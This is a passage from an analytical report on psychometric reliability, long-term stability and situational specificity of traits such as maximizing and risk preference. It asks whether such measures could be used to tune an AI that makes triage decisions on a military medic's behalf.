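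### Why groups need less

By the usual standards, 0.78 is respectable. Hedge's team cites a common scheme in which 0.4 is moderate, 0.6 is good, and 0.8 is excellent or the level required for clinical use. The usual 0.70 threshold for alpha is for research. For important decisions about one person, the psychologist Jum Nunnally recommended at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95 in the 1978 edition of his textbook *Psychometric Theory*.

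The gap exists because errors cancel when researchers average over many people. At a reliability of 0.78, the error in one medic's score is typically 0.47 standard deviations. In the average score of 100 medics, it is a tenth of that, less than 0.05. A questionnaire can therefore work quite well for finding out whether medics maximize more than surgeons, even if it gives little information about any particular medic.

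Some researchers have concluded that low reliability does no harm at all when they compare groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu quote several of them and show that this is a mistake. Error widens the spread of scores within each group, so the difference between the groups looks smaller in relation to it:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

At a reliability of 0.78, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations would appear as 0.44. The researcher can make up for this by recruiting about 28 percent more people, but the engineers can't, because they are setting the AI for one medic. Tejeiro's team recommends its scale for research and education, but not for selecting personnel. Deciding how an AI should act on someone's behalf is much closer to selecting personnel than to research.

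Unreliability also limits how well a score can predict anything. The earlier correction for error also works in reverse:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Even if wanting the best and searching for it were perfectly related, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.78 and a search task with a reliability of 0.60 would correlate at no more than 0.68. Psychologists often report a correlation corrected for measurement error, because they want to know how closely two qualities are related. The corrected figure is less useful to the engineers, who have to set the AI from the medic's score, error included. They should therefore judge the questionnaire by how well that score predicts her decisions.

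### Asking more questions

The engineers can't recruit more copies of the medic, but they can ask her more questions. If a questionnaire has reliability ρ and someone makes it n times as long, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the new reliability:

new reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Adding statements raises reliability because the true part of each answer adds up while the errors partly cancel. To go from 0.78 to 0.90, the seven-statement scale would have to be about 2.5 times as long, or 18 statements. To reach 0.95, it would need 38. The 2002 scale, which has 13 statements and a reliability of 0.71, would need 48 statements to reach 0.90 and about 100 to reach 0.95.

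Longer scales do reach such figures. Zhu, Wang and Xie (2022), in *Maximize when valuable*, wrote 29 statements about maximizing in six areas of student life, such as food, travel and study. Among 315 students, alpha was 0.93 for the whole scale and between 0.71 and 0.89 for the separate areas. Much of the difference comes from the number of statements. An alpha of 0.93 for 29 statements implies an average correlation between them of about 0.31, and seven statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only 0.76.

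The formula works only if the new statements are as good as the old ones and measure the same thing. It is hard to write a fortieth statement about wanting the best that doesn't repeat an earlier one. Adding statements to one sitting also won't remove errors that last all day. If the medic slept badly, she may answer all 48 statements in the same mood. To reduce that error, she would have to answer on several days so the engineers could average her scores.

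### The reliability paradox

An alternative to asking people about themselves is to watch what they do. Psychologists have many laboratory tasks that consistently produce the same result. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue. Every laboratory that tried to reproduce this effect in one large project succeeded.

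Hedge and colleagues gave seven such tasks to three groups of students, 154 in all, and repeated them about three weeks later. The expected effects mostly appeared again, but the tasks often distinguished poorly between students. The intraclass correlation for the slowdown in the Stroop task was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. For the flanker task, where people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows, it was 0.40 and 0.57. For some other effects it was close to zero, and only one of the main measures exceeded 0.8. The students' answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had intraclass correlations between 0.70 and 0.91 over the same weeks, so the low values on the tasks were not simply due to erratic students.

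The researchers call this the reliability paradox. Experimenters like a task that affects everybody in much the same way, because the effect then shows up even in small samples. But when people's true scores differ little, measurement error accounts for a larger share of the differences between their results. Suppose two tasks each slow people down by 60 milliseconds on average, with an error of 20 milliseconds in each person's result. People's true slowdowns have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds in the first task and 40 in the second. The first task has the stronger effect by an experimenter's standards, because its average slowdown is 2.7 times the standard deviation of the results, compared with 1.3 times for the second. Yet its reliability is only 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.20, while the second task's is 0.80.

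Subtraction lowers reliability further. The flanker score is the difference between a person's reaction times with and without conflicting arrows. In the first group of students, the two reaction times had reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.74, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40. Reliability fell even though the error was smaller, at 15 milliseconds compared with 32 and 24, because subtraction also removed the variation between students who are generally fast and those who are generally slow.

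Researchers can build tasks that distinguish between people, but they have to design them for that purpose and check them with a retest. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with tasks redesigned to push people to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combination of two other tasks each gave reliable scores for individuals in fewer than 100 trials.

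The same holds for the probes in DARPA's programmes. Suppose that 95 out of 100 medics would accept a hospital forty minutes away if the nearest alternative were three hours away. The probe would give nearly the same result in every unit, but it would show almost nothing about how a particular medic differs from her colleagues. To measure her, researchers need many probes on which medics disagree. But she may also hesitate over those choices and could answer differently next time.

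## Stability: whether the disposition lasts for months and years

The medic's score may be a year or more old by the time the AI uses it. Suppose the army gives her whole unit the questionnaire twice, a year apart, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.56. Many medics have moved up or down the ranking, and the engineers need to know why before they can decide what to do.

Some of the change in scores may come from errors, such as misread statements and careless ticks, and some from passing states, like the medic's regret over her new car. Some medics may have changed permanently, perhaps because a casualty died while they were holding out for a better hospital. Asking more questions over several days reduces the effect of errors and passing states, but if a medic has really changed, the army has to measure her again.

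### Telling error from change

A single retest can't separate these causes. Researchers need to measure the same people in at least three rounds, called waves, preferably with two versions of the questionnaire in each. The table shows the correlations they would find in three hypothetical units.

| What moves the medics around | Two versions on the same day | One year apart | Two years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
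| Error only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Error and passing states | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Error and lasting change | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The one-year correlation is the same in every unit. A passing mood affects both versions on the same day, so they agree better with each other than with next year's answers, but the correlation doesn't fall further in the second year. With lasting change, the correlation keeps falling as the change accumulates.

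In the unit with lasting change, three waves are enough to work out how much of each there is. Suppose the reliability ρ stays the same, and true scores correlate at s from one year to the next. The one-year correlation is then ρs and the two-year correlation is ρs², so

s = 0.45 / 0.56 = 0.80 and ρ = 0.56² / 0.45 = 0.70

This assumes that the medics drift at a steady rate and don't tend to drift back. Psychologists use trait-state models for the same purpose, with fewer assumptions. These models split each score into a lasting trait, a state that fades and an error, and estimate the sizes of these parts that best reproduce all the correlations.

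A correlation shows only whether people keep their rank, but the AI's setting also depends on the score itself. If every medic's score fell by half a standard deviation, the setting for the medic should drop from ten minutes to eight and a half, even though her rank had not changed. The average score can also stay the same while half the unit changes rank.

### Maximizing: age and twins

No one seems to have published a retest of a maximizing scale over a year or more, so this section relies on the two-week retest of Spanish nurses. Saad, Sejean and colleagues (2020), in *Are Identical Twins More Similar in Their Decision Making Styles*, describe maximizing as more stable over time than other decision styles, but they tested each participant only once.

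Cheek and Schwartz cite surveys in which older people maximize less than younger people, and *Choosing to be happy?* reports the same for a large national sample. That project also asked about well-being two years later, but those answers don't show whether the maximizers were still maximizers.

Comparing age groups can mislead, because people born earlier may always have been different. *Decision-Making Competence in Older Adults* (Del Missier, Hansson and colleagues, 2020) tested how well Swedes aged 60 to 85 could apply a given decision rule. Comparing older with younger participants suggested a decline of 6 percent every five years, but when the same people were retested after five years, their scores had risen by about 1 percent. Even if maximizing does decline with age, the medics could all keep their places in the ranking.

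Twin studies provide a more indirect argument for stability. Genes don't change, so if they explain some of the differences in maximizing, one might expect those differences to last. To look for genetic effects, researchers compare how alike identical twins are, who share all their genes, with how alike fraternal twins are, who share about half. Simonson and Sela (2011), in *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making*, found a large heritable effect on maximizing, and also on preferring sure gains and compromise options. They tentatively suggest that people inherit something like "prudence", in which case maximizing may be only one sign of it.

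Saad's team gave the 2002 scale to 27 pairs of identical twins and 40 pairs of fraternal twins. The identical twins' totals differed by 6.7 points on average and the fraternal twins' by 9.1. This is weak evidence that genes influence maximizing, because the team used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. In a two-sided test, the result would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level (p is about 0.08). The difference is also suspiciously large. If only genes made twins alike, it would imply a correlation of about 0.6 between identical twins, though the scale's alpha was just 0.67. After correcting for measurement error, maximizing would then be roughly 90 percent genetic, far more than twin studies usually find for personality, so chance probably enlarged the difference. The method also assumes that identical twins don't grow up in more similar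 surroundings than fraternal twins do.

In a second study, Saad and colleagues let twins look up facts about six hotels before choosing one. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in how much they looked up, but not in the order they followed or how selective they were. How much a person looks up is closer to the attribute the engineers want, but even a strongly heritable trait can change over a lifetime, as hair colour does.

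### Risk preference in 579,114 people

Researchers have followed risk preference, the other example of an attribute in DARPA's 2025 call, for much longer. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 33 long-running surveys, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents, and calculated 74,264 retest correlations over periods of up to 20 years.

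The researchers sorted the measures into three categories. In propensity measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. In frequency measures, they report how often they do something risky, such as drinking or gambling. In behavioural measures, they do a task, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon.

The team fitted a model in which some differences between people are permanent and others fade. The retest correlation after t years is

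r(t) = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − sᵗ))

where c is the share of the reliable differences that can change, and s is how much of that share survives a year. Take a reliability of 0.61, which was the average for propensity measures, and suppose that c is 0.4 and s is 0.5. The correlation would be 0.49 after one year and 0.37 after five. After that it would hardly fall, because 60 percent of the reliable differences are permanent.

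| Category | Reliability (95% interval) | Highest and lowest by area of life | Average correlation within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | recreation 0.66, work 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | smoking 0.91, ethics 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | investment 0.33, insurance 0.21 | 0.20 |

The estimates of change were similar across the categories, with some drift but also a good deal of long-term stability. The behavioural tasks had more error, even though most of them had many trials and most of the propensity and frequency measures were a single question. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a highly structured task may leave little room for personal tendencies, and that skill with numbers may affect the results. The tasks were less reliable even than questionnaires about people's moods. The propensity and frequency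 measures were somewhat less stable than the major personality traits, but close to them.

DARPA's probes are more like these tasks than like a question about attitude to risk. At a reliability of 0.25, about 42 percent of people would move to the other side of the median if they took the same task again immediately. Eleven such tasks combined would in theory match the nurses' questionnaire's reliability of 0.78, but only if they all measured the same thing.

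Different measures of risk preference probably don't capture the same disposition. The average correlation between any two of them was 0.17. Propensity measures correlated at 0.15 with behavioural measures and 0.06 with frequency measures, while frequency and behavioural measures correlated at 0.02. Correcting for measurement error raises these three figures only to about 0.38, 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. Bagaïni's team also found that reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended a good deal on whether the measures belonged to the same category and concerned the same area of life. A medic's risk score could therefore be fairly stable for years and still depend mostly on which measure the army chose.

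People's answers to propensity questions are most stable in middle age, so an army with many medics in their twenties would have to retest them sooner than a hospital would retest its older surgeons.

Surveys a year apart miss day-to-day changes. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports on 2,266 people who made choices about risk and delay every day during part of 2020. Their risk aversion and patience varied from day to day with the change in national COVID-19 hospitalizations, although comparing the averages of whole survey waves suggested stability. If the news made everyone more cautious at once, their ranking may have stayed the same. But an army that measured one medic on a day of bad news and her colleague on a day of good news would mistake the effect of the news for a difference between them.

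### Decision-making competence after five and eleven years

The longest follow-up of decision tests measured decision-making competence, the ability to follow accepted rules for good decisions, such as ignoring money that one can't get back. DARPA excludes this ability from its attributes. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (2018), Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues compared the scores of 146 people at 19 and at 30. Overall scores correlated at 0.50, or about 0.63 after correction for measurement error using the team's own reliability estimates. This is high for an eleven-year gap at that age, especially since the participants took a youth version of the test first and an adult version later.

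Part of the overall score's stability reflects general ability, because the correlation fell to 0.33 when the researchers controlled for two measures of intelligence. Stability also varied widely between tasks. Applying decision rules correlated at 0.55 across the eleven years, but judging how much one knows correlated at −0.03 and consistency in judging risks at 0.07. An overall score can be fairly stable even when most of its parts aren't, so engineers who need one of the parts can't rely on the stability of the overall score.

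Del Missier and colleagues estimated reliability in both waves, so one can correct their five-year correlations for measurement error. Resistance to framing means judging an option the same way regardless of how it is described, for example whether beef is called 80 percent lean or 20 percent fat.

| Task | Average score, first and second wave | Correlation over five years | Corrected for error |
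|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | 3.93 and 3.83 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Applying decision rules | 0.72 and 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | 4.59 and 4.60 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

Before correction for measurement error, resistance to sunk costs looks less stable than applying decision rules. After correction, it looks almost perfectly stable, and nearly all the change in people's ranks was error. However, with only 278 people, the true value could be anything from about 0.75 upwards. For framing, the average barely changed but people's ranks changed a lot, and error explains only part of that. Del Missier's team points out that two waves are too few to trace how people change. The correction also can't remove the effects of temporary states.

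### The same kidney dilemmas, up to twenty times

Triage probes require moral choices, and researchers have repeated some choices of this kind over days rather than years. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and obesity. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six dilemmas appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides swapped and their features listed in a different order.

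The team measured stability as the percentage of times a participant made their more frequent choice in a repeated dilemma. Stability was above 99 percent on the three easy dilemmas and 86 to 88 percent on the three controversial ones. The lowest possible score is 50 percent, but someone who tossed a coin all twenty times would score about 59 percent on average. Based on the reported averages and spreads, two answers by the same person to the same controversial dilemma would match an estimated 80 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the analysis never changed their answer to any dilemma.

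Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one dilemma), and when asked to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2 percent of the time. Participants wavered most when they gave the two patients similar priority. The researchers measured priority by using all of a participant's answers to estimate the weight given to each feature, then adding up the weights for each patient. Answers were less stable when the two sums were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability on the controversial dilemmas.

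This is a problem for any system that learns a person's values from questions. Easy cases reveal little about where someone draws the line, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to hard cases are both the most informative and the least stable.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person matched on 79.6 percent of the pairs, only about six points more than the 73.4 percent for models of two different people. This probably understates the gap, because each model in the comparison between people was trained on all of a person's sessions, while each model in the comparison within a person was trained on only one.

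Boerstler's team concludes that a single session may be enough where answers are clear or where 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable, but that decisions as grave as who gets a kidney should not rest on one session. The participants were mostly Americans recruited online who had nothing at stake, and doctors might answer more consistently. But the results fit earlier work the team cites, in which 8 to 20 percent of people changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few lives to save more.

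### Invented on the spot or observed with noise

Two weeks is too short for much lasting change, so most of the inconsistency in participants' answers about kidneys must come from error or passing states. Perhaps each participant had fixed priorities, and the answers reflected them with some noise. Or perhaps participants had no settled view of these particular patients and worked one out each time, starting from whatever came to mind.

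Boerstler and colleagues add that a participant may be indifferent between two patients, in which case choosing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday is consistent. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies indecision in kidney choices instead of assuming that people strictly prefer one of the patients. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which puts similar dilemmas to language models, describes hesitation as pervasive in studies of people.

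The finding about close calls doesn't settle the matter, because both accounts predict more wavering when the patients seem about equal. The main evidence that Boerstler's team offers for a change in how people decide doesn't settle it either. An imaginary participant who always followed the same list of rules produced models that agreed on 88.6 percent of pairs, compared with 79.6 percent for the real participants. But the imaginary participant never made a mistake, and a person with fixed priorities who sometimes slipped at random would also fall below 88.6 percent. A better benchmark would slip as often as real people do.

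The pattern of the switches would be more informative. If they are random noise, an unusual answer shouldn't help predict the next one, and two answers on the same day should agree no more often than two answers a week apart. If people work out their priorities afresh each day, the switches should cluster by day. Someone who happens to think a lot about waiting times on Tuesday, for example, will favour the patients who have waited longest in all of Tuesday's dilemmas. Researchers can make this comparison by showing each dilemma twice per session, as the larger kidney study did, although people may remember their earlier answer. Researchers could also try to cause the switches. If reading about a patient who died on the waiting list reliably changes the next ten answers, the preference depends on the moment, and simple noise can't explain the change. The daily changes in risk aversion during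 the pandemic are evidence of this kind, since random noise would not follow the hospital figures.

### When to measure again

If the medic has fixed preferences and her answers are merely noisy, the army needs to measure her only once. It can ask many questions, average the answers and use the result for as long as she serves. If passing states change her preferences, it should spread the questions over several days, but it doesn't need to repeat them every year. It would still have to decide whether the AI should follow her usual preference or the one she has today.

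If she forms her preferences on the spot, more sessions won't converge on a true answer, however they are scheduled. They would show how her answers vary, which the profile could record as a distribution. The army would do better to ask her under conditions like those in which the AI will act, since a quiet classroom may prompt different considerations from a field hospital.

Lasting change is the only one of these problems that calls for regular retesting, and how regular depends on how fast people change. If true scores correlate at s from one year to the next and drift steadily, a score that is t years old is as informative about the medic today as a new score with a reliability of

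ρ × s²ᵗ

At the rate implied by Parker's follow-up, s is about 0.96, so a score with a reliability of 0.70 would be worth 0.59 after two years. At the rate for resistance to framing among older Swedes, s is about 0.8, and the same score would be worth 0.45 after one year and 0.29 after two. An army could reasonably wait several years before retesting at the first rate, but would have to retest every year at the second. The army could find out which rate is closer for maximizing by giving a few hundred medics two versions of the questionnaire each year for three years.

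## Situational specificity: whether people keep one style across kinds of decision

A disposition can last for years and still apply to only one kind of decision. The medic might hold out for the best flat, car and holiday all her life, yet take the first acceptable hospital every time. Retesting her wouldn't reveal this, because she would give the same answers about flats each year. The engineers can use those answers only if situational specificity is low, meaning that the people who search longest when shopping are mostly the ones who search longest when arranging an evacuation.

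### Mischel's challenge

The psychologist Walter Mischel raised this problem for traits in general in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which reviewed studies that had observed the same people in several situations. Fleeson (2004) recounts in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that the correlations between behaviour in one situation and another were consistently no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. The most talkative people at a party, for example, were often not the most talkative in a seminar. This was a problem for believers in traits in a way that everybody talking less in a seminar would not have been.

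In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at the table. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) reports that the average correlation in the boys' behavior between situations was about 0.14, and that the result shocked Newcomb into changing fields.

Mischel made a second claim, about questionnaires. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between a questionnaire score and almost anything they measured by other means. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, replies that correlations of this size, or up to the 0.40 that a later review allowed, are no smaller than many famous effects of situations on behaviour. He also says they are enough for a correct either-or prediction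 65 to 70 percent of the time. (With a split at the median, the figure is 60 to 63 percent.)

### Averages and single decisions

Seymour Epstein gave the most influential reply. He accepted that behaviour is often highly specific to the situation, but argued that a single act is too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait. He said researchers should average a person's behaviour over many occasions, so that the peculiarities of each occasion cancel out.

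The Spearman-Brown formula shows how well this works, with situations in place of questions. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at only 0.14, as it did at Newcomb's camp, a boy's average over 21 situations should still correlate at 0.77 with his average over 21 others of the same sort. But averaging helps much less in forecasting what he will do next. If r is the correlation between two single situations and R is the reliability of the average, then

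correlation between the average and one new act = √(r × R)

Even a perfectly reliable average (R = 1) can't do better than √r, which is 0.37 for Newcomb's boys.

| Situations averaged | r = 0.14: forecast of another average | r = 0.14: forecast of one new act | r = 0.30: forecast of another average | r = 0.30: forecast of one new act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
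| 21 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Mischel was therefore right about single occasions, and Epstein about averages. Fleeson found both patterns in people's daily lives. For a few weeks, his participants used electronic organizers to rate, several times a day, how extraverted, conscientious and so on they were being, on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other, and it varied as much as their emotions did. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages for another. With 35 ratings a week, single ratings need to correlate at only about 0.2 to produce that result.

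An AI that acts for the medic makes one decision at a time. Suppose that medics' average waiting times have a standard deviation of three minutes, and that their waiting times in any two evacuations correlate at 0.30. Each medic's waiting times would then vary around her own average with a standard deviation of about 4.6 minutes, on top of anything that makes all medics wait longer or shorter. If the medic's true average is ten minutes, she would wait less than five and a half minutes or more than fourteen and a half in about a third of evacuations. An AI that always waits ten minutes would match her average over a year, which might be enough for scheduling helicopters, but each casualty is affected by whether the AI waits when she would have waited.

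### If-then patterns

Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that some of the variation around a person's average, which this report has so far treated as noise, is as characteristic of the person as the average itself. One child may become aggressive when an adult tells him off but not when another child approaches him, while a second child does the reverse. The two could have the same average level of aggression, but anyone who knew them would expect them to react differently in each situation.

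Their evidence also came from a summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. The researchers recorded how each child reacted to five kinds of event: another child teasing or provoking him, another child approaching him in a friendly way, and an adult praising him, warning him or giving him time out. They scored each reaction relative to the other children's in the same situation, which removed the effect the situation had on all the children. Then they split the observations into two sets and checked whether each child's five scores had the same pattern of highs and lows in both.

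The two patterns correlated at 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. If a child's behaviour were only a general tendency plus noise, the patterns would on average be unrelated. The pattern for verbal aggression was just as stable (0.48) across the three unpleasant events alone, so the children were responding to more than whether an event was pleasant.

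These children were at the camp because of behaviour problems, and adults at work may have weaker patterns. Funder's doubt is more general. He cites a 2008 study in which people's average levels of behaviour had a stability of about 0.80 and their if-then patterns only about 0.30. Researchers measure a pattern by subtracting out the person's average, which leaves proportionally more error, as it did with the reaction times in the flanker task. Funder also points out that traits have proved useful for predicting outcomes such as careers and marriages, and that nobody had yet shown the same for if-then patterns.

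The second objection matters less to an engineer, because she wants to predict what the medic would do in this evacuation and doesn't need to predict the medic's decisions about marriage. The low stability is a bigger problem for the engineer, because a pattern that correlates at 0.30 with itself is a poor basis for a setting unless she can collect many more observations.

People may also base their self-descriptions on their patterns. When Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of 63 college students, those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than those who didn't. But their if-then patterns were stable, with a correlation near 0.5, while the other students' patterns were hardly stable. So a medic who agrees that she never settles for second best could be right that she is predictable, even if she settles every time in some kinds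 of situation.

### A trait as a distribution

Fleeson proposed treating a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behaviour. On this view, an extravert acts extraverted more often than other people do, but still acts introverted quite regularly. People also differ reliably in how much their behaviour varies. Cohn and colleagues similarly record an attribute as a distribution, rather than labelling a medic as someone who always puts survival first.

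A distribution is more accurate than a single score, but it doesn't show which situations lead to which behavior. One medic might wait twelve minutes for a better hospital when the casualty is stable and two minutes when he is bleeding. Another might do the opposite because she thinks a bleeding casualty needs the best surgeon available. If half of their casualties are bleeding, both medics have the same distribution, with half their waits at two minutes and half at twelve. For either medic, an AI that drew its waiting time at random from this distribution would be ten minutes out in half of all evacuations. One that always used the average of seven minutes would be five minutes out every time. To match either medic, the AI has to know which casualties she waits longer for.

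### Twenty-nine kinds of choice

Most of this evidence is about sociability, aggression and conscientiousness. For maximizing, the most direct test is *Maximizing Without Borders* (Kokkoris, 2019). Participants rated on a six-point scale whether they wanted the best choice or were content with a satisfactory one in each of 29 domains: eleven consumer goods, from bottled water to cars; eleven services and experiences, such as films, restaurants and holidays; and seven life decisions, including jobs, friends and partners. They also completed the Diab scale, which measures maximizing in general.

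In the first study, 132 Americans completed the general scale, and 78 of them answered the questions about domains three days later. The delay was meant to keep their mood in one sitting from affecting both sets of answers. Kokkoris preregistered the second study, in which 227 participants in Austria answered everything in one session, with an unrelated task between the two sets of questions.

| Domains | Study 1 | Study 2 | Pooled (95% interval) | Shared variance |
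|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.47) | 14% |
| Services and experiences | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 (0.15 to 0.36) | 7% |
| Life decisions | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.41 (0.32 to 0.50) | 17% |

Kokkoris concludes that maximizing transcends decision domains, and the results partly support this. General maximizing was related to all three groups of decisions in two countries, and its link with life decisions was at least as strong as its link with shopping. But a linear relation with the general score leaves between 83 and 93 percent of the variance in each group of decisions unexplained.

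The correlations in the table are also with averages over seven or eleven domains, which are easier to predict than single domains. General maximizing correlated at 0.42 in the first study and 0.41 in the second with the average over all 29 domains. Given the alphas that Kokkoris reports for the 29 answers, its correlation with a single domain must have been about 0.23 and 0.19, or 4 to 5 percent shared variance. Consistent with this, the general score was significantly related to only 16 of the 29 domains in the first study and 22 in the second, where a correlation of about 0.13 was enough for significance.

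The alphas depend on how closely the domains correlate, so they also allow a comparison with Newcomb's boys. If the answers were about equally spread in every domain, the average correlation between two domains was about 0.28 among the Americans and 0.19 among the Austrians. For two domains from different groups, such as a laptop and a partner, the averages were about 0.24 and 0.15. So whether an Austrian participant wanted the best laptop predicted his standards for a partner about as well as how much one of Newcomb's boys talked at table predicted his behaviour elsewhere at camp.

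Some of this weakness comes from measurement error, because a single answer about laptops is not very reliable. If such answers had a reliability of 0.5, correcting both measures for error would raise the 0.19 to about 0.30. Other features of the studies probably make the correlations too high. Both measures are self-reports, as in Diab's study of hypothetical dilemmas, and here the questions are almost the same. All the answers are also about wanting the best, which is only loosely related to searching for it.

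Kokkoris recommends that future studies use behavioural tasks and include medical and financial decisions. Until someone does this, the engineers have no direct evidence of how far maximizing carries over from shopping to an evacuation.

### When the setting changes the maximizer

The same person may also maximize more in some circumstances than in others within one domain. Cheek and Schwartz describe a 2015 study by Lin in which maximizers showed a different pattern of choices in public than in private, while satisficers did not. If the medic is like Lin's maximizers, her answers to probes in front of an instructor could differ from the decisions she makes alone at night, and the difference would be larger than for a colleague with a low maximizing score.

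They also describe a study by Shiner from the same year, in which maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers after choices they could not reverse, but more satisfied after choices they could, at least in the short term. This is weaker evidence for situational specificity because it concerns satisfaction, not how long people searched. It does show that a claim such as "maximizers are dissatisfied with what they choose" can be true in one setting and false in another.

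Ma and Roese (2014), in *The maximizing mindset*, go further and propose that maximizing is a frame of mind that a situation can trigger. In their experiments, this mindset made people regret their purchases more, made them more likely to return or exchange them, and affected how things tasted to them, but only when they learned that they had not got the best. The mindset also carried over from one domain to another, which makes it harder to infer a trait from a person's behaviour. If a medic spends the morning comparing laptops and then holds out for a better hospital, an observer might attribute the similarity to a lasting disposition when the morning's shopping caused it.

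A trait could still be involved, because people could differ in how easily a situation puts them into the mindset, just as some people lose their temper more easily than others. The army would then want to know which situations trigger it in each medic, which the existing questionnaires don't measure.

### Tough officers and individual cases

Like the medic, police officers have to make discretionary decisions about people they have just met. In her doctoral dissertation, *When "Tough" Cops Divert and "Soft" Cops Charge*, Slothower (2019) tested whether officers who are generally tough on crime also treat individual suspects more harshly. She gave 34 officers in a large urban force an attitude survey and 20 written cases. For each case, the officers decided whether to send the suspect to court or deal with him outside it, listed the details that mattered, such as a criminal record or alcohol,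 and said which way each one pushed them. They made 645 decisions and listed 2,241 details.

Officers' general attitudes had little or no effect on their decisions in most of the analyses. Their decisions depended more on whether they read the details of a case as signs that the suspect could reform or was incorrigible. They often read the same detail in opposite ways. The exception was the toughest quarter of officers, who were more likely to see suspects as incorrigible and less likely to keep them out of court.

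The contrast between attitudes and interpretations is probably too strong. An officer who had already decided to prosecute could have called the suspect incorrigible to justify the decision, in which case the interpretation would predict the decision without having caused it. The study also covered many decisions but only 34 officers, with eight or nine in the toughest quarter, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of attitude.

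It still suggests how a general setting could fail. Slothower imagines two officers who enter the same bar after a fight. One sees a vulnerable elderly victim and the other sees a rough old alcoholic, so they could decide differently even if their values were identical. Similarly, two medics who care equally about finding the best hospital may disagree about whether a casualty can survive the wait. An AI with the right number of minutes but its own view of the casualty would not decide as either medic does. If one officer always treated drunkenness as an excuse and another never did, those habits would be if-then patterns of the kind that Mischel and Shoda described, and researchers could measure them.

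### What would count against invariance

Cohn and colleagues answer much of this with what they call the principle of invariance. They argue that a person's visible choices change with the context while the attribute behind them stays the same. Their example is a medic who gives high priority to saving the most lives. She starts with the casualties who are most likely to survive, and once enough of them are safe, she turns to the most critical ones. Her priority is the same throughout, so a researcher who ignored the principle would mistake a sensible adjustment for inconsistency.

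The example is convincing, and many apparent inconsistencies are surely like this. But the principle can be made to fit any result. Staying with the likely survivors would also have expressed the medic's priority. Lin's maximizers could have an unchanging wish to look better than others, which shows only when others are watching. As long as researchers can choose the explanation after seeing the choices, no observation could count against the claim that an attribute is unchanged, and an engineer could not use the principle to predict what the medic will do next.

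To make it testable, the team would have to say beforehand how the attribute appears in each situation, including how many saved lives are "enough". The next step is to check whether medics who rank high on the attribute in one situation also rank high in another. Researchers could give 200 medics two sets of probes, one in which nobody has been treated yet and one in which four casualties are already safe, and repeat both sets to estimate reliability. The correlation between the two sets, corrected for measurement error, would measure how well the medics keep their order, even if they all shifted towards critical casualties in the second set.

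A low correlation alone would not refute the principle. In the team's own example, the medic with the high score ends up choosing as a medic with a low score would. If everybody treats the most critical casualty at that stage, the earlier scores have no differences left to predict. It would count against invariance if medics still differed reliably in the second set of decisions but their scores on the first set didn't predict how. Suppose each set has a reliability of 0.60 but they correlate at only 0.20. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.33, so the two sets mostly measure different tendencies. Repeatable reversals would be stronger evidence, for instance if one medic consistently favours likely survivors more than her colleague does at the start and less than her colleague does later.

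The first medic may well just have a lower threshold for "enough", as a defender could reply. But the threshold is then a second attribute, which the army has to measure and the engineers have to set.

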